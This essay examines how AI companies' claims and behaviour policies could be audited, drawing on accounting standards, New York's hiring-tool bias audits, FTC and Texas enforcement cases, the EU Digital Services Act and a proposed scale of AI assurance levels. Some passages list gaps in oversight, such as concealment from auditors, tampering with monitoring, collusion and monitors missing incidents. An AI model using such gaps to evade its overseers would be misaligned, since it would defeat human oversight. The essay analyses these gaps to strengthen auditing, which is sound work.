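Developers have been moving from detailed rules towards general principles. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. The constitution mainly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports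 that the update also retired much of the detailed guidance on style.

OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules make violations easier to identify, but similarly argues that they often fail to anticipate a situation and can lead to bad results when a model follows them rigidly.

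The CPR case supports the developers. An auditor applying the detailed wording could have consistently failed a model for giving the more useful answer. In ISAE 3000's terms, such a criterion may be reliable but not relevant.

The move to principles may also reduce checkability less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues' graders disagreed even about the older, more detailed Spec. Rules about style, such as keeping refusals to one sentence, are easy to check, but few people hire auditors to check them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and considers the new one similar to the old in both philosophy and practice.

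But when a principle allows almost any answer, a company could follow it in very different ways from one month to the next and pass every audit. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence. All the OpenAI models refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. The graders passed every answer. This resembles the ICAEW's description of a vague rule, under which two materially different accounts of the same facts can both be acceptable.

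Worked examples could restore some of the lost precision, because graders could compare a new answer with a case the company has already decided. The examples are useful only if they cover cases reasonable people disagree about. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of OpenAI's update is that many of its new examples have "overdetermined" answers, so they don't show what to do in difficult cases.

Firm rules alone don't solve the problem, because they aren't always easy to check. "Never help anyone make a biological weapon" allows no exceptions, but a grader still has to decide what counts as help. The email rule is firm and easy to check, because separate systems record the events it refers to. Developers could write more rules like this for agents, whose actions leave records, even if they rely on principles for conversation.

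A behaviour document describes how a company wants its models to behave, which isn't the same as claiming that they do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully meet its updated Model Spec. Before an auditor can test compliance, OpenAI would have to state which parts of the Spec its models follow, how often and under what conditions.

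### How accountants audit a judgement

Financial auditors also check figures that depend on judgement. The furniture maker's customers owe it $10 million, but some will not pay, and the company has to estimate how much it will lose. Under AS 2501, the PCAOB's standard on estimates, the auditor can test how the company made its estimate, develop an independent estimate, look at what happened after the date of the accounts, or combine these approaches.

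The independent estimate can be a range, so the auditor doesn't have to know the exact loss to reject a figure that is clearly too low. Suppose the evidence supports a loss of between $350,000 and $500,000. If the company has recorded $400,000, the auditor can accept it. If it has recorded $250,000, the auditor treats the $100,000 difference between that figure and the bottom of the range as a misstatement.

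An auditor of an AI policy could use several graders in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three graders flagged between 35.5 and 48.1 percent of answers. A claim that graders would flag no more than 50 percent of those answers holds for all three, and a claim of no more than 30 percent fails for all three. A claim of no more than 40 percent depends on the grader, so the auditor should report the disagreement rather than choose a side. The range covers only the three readings these graders happened to adopt, whereas an accountant must support each end of the range with evidence.

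Accountants test the process a company uses to produce its estimates, and this method also works fairly well for compliance with a written policy. The auditor can check whether the company wrote down its interpretation of the policy, trained its graders on it and had them judge some answers independently. Accountants also look for bias across estimates that seem reasonable individually. If a company always reports the figure from the most lenient of its three graders, the auditor should treat the results as biased even though each figure is within the reasonable range.

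Later events help much less here. An auditor can eventually see whether the furniture maker's customers paid, but no later event will prove whether a science course without evolution complied with the Spec. The closest equivalent is a ruling by the company on what its policy means. The auditor should get rulings on a set of hard cases before the test and have the graders apply them, so that the company can't choose the reading that suits its results.

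## What have real audits of AI claims established?

Since 2023, auditors and regulators have examined claims about AI systems under laws and agreements that ask very different things of them.

| Case | Claim or duty | Evidence examined | What the evidence could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's law on hiring tools | Employers must publish a bias audit, with no pass mark | How often a tool selects people of each sex and race | A ratio for whatever data the auditor received |
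| The EU's Digital Services Act | Large platforms must assess and reduce the risks they create | The platform's systems, processes and records | An opinion on whether the platform met its duties |
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, which sells AI documentation tools to hospitals | Fewer than one severe error in 100,000 | The company's advertised error rates | No agreed figure |
| The US Federal Trade Commission and Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text | 98.3 percent accuracy | Test results published by the developers of the underlying model | The figure applied only to academic text |
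| The White House accord with six AI companies | Controls on the most advanced models work | None yet | Nothing yet |

### A ratio anyone can compute

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to set up outside audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check each tool every year for differences by sex and race, and must publish a summary. Because the law specifies a calculation, its auditors have less to disagree about than the graders of OpenAI's Model Spec, who disagreed about what its words meant.

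When a tool screens applicants, a group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool advances. The group's impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job. The tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

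US regulators use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method harms a group. Local Law 144 specifies how to measure the ratio but doesn't adopt this or any other threshold, so no employer can pass or fail. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. One reason is that an employer whose tool has a very low ratio may keep using it unchanged, provided that the employer publishes the audit.

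Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. It applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and two employers with the same tool can reach different conclusions about how much it assists them. Gerchick's team found audits for only about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98 percent of those companies use applicant-tracking software. Much of that software may fall outside the law. The published audits therefore can't represent hiring tools in general.

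### Why a correct ratio may say little

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published up to early November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Without the law, the public would probably not have known this. Ratios that look good are harder to interpret.

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits reported missing data of this kind. Suppose another 20 women had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If the tool rejected them all, the women's actual selection rate would be 40/120 and their impact ratio 0.67. If it advanced them all, the rate would be 60/120 and the ratio 1. The published ratio would be 0.8 in either case.

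Gerchick's team calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that the lowest possible value was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios. This figure rests on the unlikely assumption that everyone with missing data belonged to the same group. When the researchers instead divided the missing applicants among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. Several audits lacked data for far more applicants than they included, so their ratios remain very uncertain even under the milder assumption.

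The ratio may also measure the wrong decision. When a tool gives scores, the law bases the ratio on the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33, even though the ratio of 1 was calculated correctly.

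The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them advance 50 men and 50 women, and the tenth advances 50 men and 25 women. The pooled ratio of women's to men's selection rates is 0.475 / 0.50 = 0.95, and the tenth employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data had gone into the audit on its website.

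If there is too little real data, the auditor may use "test data", as 16 percent of the reports did. Practice varied widely. In at least one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the ratios of selection rates calculated from them had nothing to do with the tool. In another, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

The ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. A rubric for harmful answers will leave much more room for disagreement than this formula, which involves only one division.

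Auditors' independence affects the evidence here mainly through their access to data. The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the tool or the employer, but they still depend on employers and vendors for data, and Groves and colleagues found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting it. They also found wide disagreement about who counts as a legitimate auditor. One auditor passed tools on various standards even where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick's team found no failing result in that auditor's published audits.

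Companies then advertised more than the audits had tested. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Two disputed accuracy figures

New York's law requires a measurement even when no one has made a claim for it to test. In each of two other cases, a company advertised a precise claim and a regulator asked what measurement it was based on.

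Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Healthcare Dive reported that Texas attorney general Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, which it said was not a financial settlement.

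The two advertised limits are the same, since 0.001 percent is one in 100,000. A hospital would need to know what separates a critical error from a severe one, who classified the errors, and how many notes were checked. By the zero-failure bound, supporting such a rate takes about 300,000 notes with no errors of that kind. "Likely inaccurate" is a judgement about the company's evidence and gives no other rate, so the dispute left hospitals without an agreed figure.

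The Workado case went further because the relevant test results were public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out its allegations in the complaint *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*. Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, advertised that its detector could tell with 98.3 percent accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. Students in Norway had built the model inside the detector for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT, and put it online with their test results.

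According to the complaint, the 98.3 percent figure came from the students' tests on academic text, while Workado sold the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing. On a mix of non-academic human and AI texts, the students' best accuracy was 74.5 percent, and the model detected only 53.2 percent of the AI-written ones. Workado also advertised that the detector worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training. Workado ran no tests of its own for these conditions.

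The FTC made this case by tracing the advertised number to its source and comparing the test conditions with those in the advertisement. It didn't have to test the detector itself. An auditor would say the evidence was real but not relevant to the claim.

An FTC press release described 53 percent as the detector's "accuracy rate" on general content, but in the complaint that figure is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. If the 53.2 and 74.5 percent figures came from the same test, with 500 texts of each kind, the model caught 266 of the AI texts and classified 745 of all 1,000 texts correctly. It must then have passed 479 of the 500 human texts, or 95.8 percent. The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss, but on these assumptions the detector wrongly flagged 21 human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged about 250.

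Accuracy also depends on the mixture of texts. If only one text in ten were written by AI, the same detector would be right 0.1 × 53.2 + 0.9 × 95.8 = 91.5 percent of the time. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often the detector wrongly flags human texts (4.2 percent here), which matters to a student accused of cheating, or how often it misses AI texts, which may matter more to a teacher.

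The settlement in the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Financial auditors similarly require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. The timeliness requirement suits products that change every few months. The company must also keep the evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. That would let an outsider repeat the FTC's comparison, which needed no access to the company.

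### Duties without a number

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Unlike New York's law, it sets no formula for many of the duties that the auditors check. For example, a platform must assess the serious risks from its service, including its recommendation algorithms, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them.

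Somebody has to turn those words into criteria. For the risk to children, an auditor could ask whether the platform listed the ways its recommendations might harm them, chose a measure against each, and checked whether the measures worked. The auditor can answer the first two questions from documents, but the third requires data on what children saw and a judgement about how much improvement counts as effective.

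The European Commission's rules for these audits call for reasonable assurance and, as accountants do, divide audit risk into inherent, control and detection risk. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor can't reach an opinion on some point, the report must explain why. An auditor who couldn't obtain the data on children's feeds would therefore have to report the gap, whereas a New York auditor can publish a ratio even if most applicants are missing from the data.

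Even a positive opinion is limited in scope. If a platform assessed its risks carefully and adopted sensible measures, an auditor could properly conclude that it had met its duty to assess risks, even if its recommendations went on doing harm that nobody had foreseen.

### How deep an outside review can go

Outside reviews of the companies that build the most advanced models have so far been voluntary. Two examples are the review of DeepMind's safety case and METR's review of Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6, which METR rated "Uncertain". In both, the reviewers judged how well the evidence supported the developer's argument that a model was safe enough. Reviewers can find a weak inference quickly this way, but they rely on the company for most of the facts.

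Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much a given audit rules out.

| Level | Duration | Access | Example of a conclusion | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | In three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
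| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, full safety cases, interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
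| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus inspection of hardware and unannounced visits by several separate teams | The company kept to agreed limits on training for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. They very roughly estimated that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at AAL-3 and AAL-4.

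Brundage and colleagues see AAL-1 as the starting point for all frontier AI, and want the leading developers to move up to AAL-2 soon. An audit at either level would not reliably detect a company that set out to deceive its auditor. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, and they concede that some other fields wouldn't call such work an audit. The name "limited assurance" may mislead an accountant, because it isn't clear that the absence of a dangerous ability is a suitable subject for ISAE 3000 at either of that standard's levels of assurance.

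At higher levels of the AAL scale, the auditor is more certain, but the claims in the examples are further from the behaviour that worries the public. The AAL-1 example is about what a model can do. Half of the AAL-2 example is about whether the company followed a procedure. The AAL-3 and AAL-4 examples are about training runs and hardware, and neither mentions the model's answers. The scale's designers don't discuss this shift at length.

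This partly reflects the choice of examples, since an auditor at the higher levels would also test the models, with much better access. But large training runs are also easier to verify than behaviour, because a company has a finite number of them and each requires chips and electricity whose use can be measured. An AAL-4 auditor could be nearly certain that no secret run had taken place and still be quite unsure how the disclosed model would respond to an untested request.

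### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

An outside evaluator of AI systems usually has no power to make a developer correct a problem, so the effect of a finding depends on what the developer chooses to do. A financial auditor, by contrast, can refuse to sign a clean opinion until the company corrects a material error.

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard University's Belfer Center, examined 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. It classified 211 findings as evidence of a credible safety hazard in an identifiable company's models, and 179 of those met its preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86 percent, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case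 led to binding action.

The researchers started from other people's reports and looked for a matching entry in the company's public record, which is the right way to find omissions. But they could see only the public record, and they counted a response only if it explicitly credited the finding. A company that quietly retrained its model after reading a report would appear to have done nothing, so the 86 percent is closer to an upper limit on how often companies failed to act.

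An auditor with access to a company's internal records could narrow this down by taking the company's share of the 154 findings, checking whether the model or its filters later changed, and repeating the original tests to see whether the faults were gone. The list is finite and outsiders wrote it, which is unusual in this field.

State laws may produce more evidence of this kind. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own methods of managing risk, but it requires them to disclose the evidence behind those methods and gives public bodies the power to verify the developers' claims. As passed, it didn't require an outside audit. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and says that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

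The law could still help auditors, since they can check a company's conduct against its published framework. A more detailed framework would be more useful, but a company that expects to be audited against its own framework has a reason to keep it vague. The Carnegie report lists the level of detail among the choices that California has yet to settle.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which "super intelligence" refers broadly to AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later statements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that each company should establish:

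1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
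4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

It also gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on dates and promised to hire their auditors by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027 they must have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

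Each company is to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. An auditor who followed ISAE 3000 would want to see suitable criteria first, but here they would have to trust each company to write good ones later. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually solve this problem.

Even the auditor's task is uncertain. According to the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work, but the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, has the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitored the models every day would be one of the controls, and would later have to assess their own work.

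The reported terms also don't specify which controls the auditor must test, what access they get, what level of assurance they must reach or whether anyone outside the company will read the result. A three-week review at AAL-1 and a multiyear engagement at AAL-3 would both seem to satisfy the accord. The terms don't define independence either, though the company hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. An auditor whom the client can easily replace is in a weak position to insist on seeing a log that the client would rather withhold. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3.

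### From behaviour to procedure

New York's auditors at least try to measure how a tool affects applicants, whereas only the first of the accord's four layers examines the models. The second layer checks the controls, the third is an outside check of the same controls, and the fourth oversees the people who did these checks.

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, described this tendency in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of public life. Power starts from the fact that auditors need something they can audit. When the quality of the work is hard to examine, they examine the organisation's system for managing quality instead. The organisation then has a reason to expand that system and to describe its work in terms an auditor can check. Some organisations carry on working much as before and produce extra paperwork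 for the auditors. In others, staff change their work to score well and neglect whatever nobody measures. In both cases, the public can be reassured by the audit while learning little about the work.

New York's Local Law 144 offers a small example. It sets no minimum ratio, but auditors in most of the interviews by Groves and colleagues said they had to address the four-fifths rule to satisfy their clients, even though they considered it a flawed target. Employers wanted a ratio above 0.8 because that threshold existed. Brundage and colleagues fear something similar for frontier developers and list preventing a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing. Nobody has yet shown that AI audits have reshaped a frontier developer in the way Power describes, and there have been too few audits to expect that.

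The argument for auditing procedures is that some outcomes are too rare to sample. Nobody can estimate how often a model helps to cause a catastrophe by counting catastrophes, but a company's procedures apply often enough to examine. If the company released twelve models last year and its policy requires a set of tests before each release, the auditor can check all twelve releases. Accountants must likewise test internal controls when checking the accounting entries alone would not be enough.

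Auditors can also test controls in operation, beyond checking the paperwork. Suppose a company says that its staff review every conversation its monitoring system flags as dangerous. The auditor could slip 59 staged conversations about pathogens into the system without warning. If the staff caught all 59, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that the procedure misses at most 5 percent of conversations like those. This test measures the behaviour of the company and its monitoring system, not that of the AI being monitored.

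The defence is weaker where the link between the control and the harm is uncertain. It is easy to see why matching invoices with shipping papers would stop false sales, but much less clear that a company that runs every required test and holds every required meeting will end up with a safe model. By the PCAOB's standard for significant risks, an auditor who tested only a developer's controls would have done only part of the work required. In July 2026, for example, an auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic had searched its transcripts for break-ins, although the search missed one.
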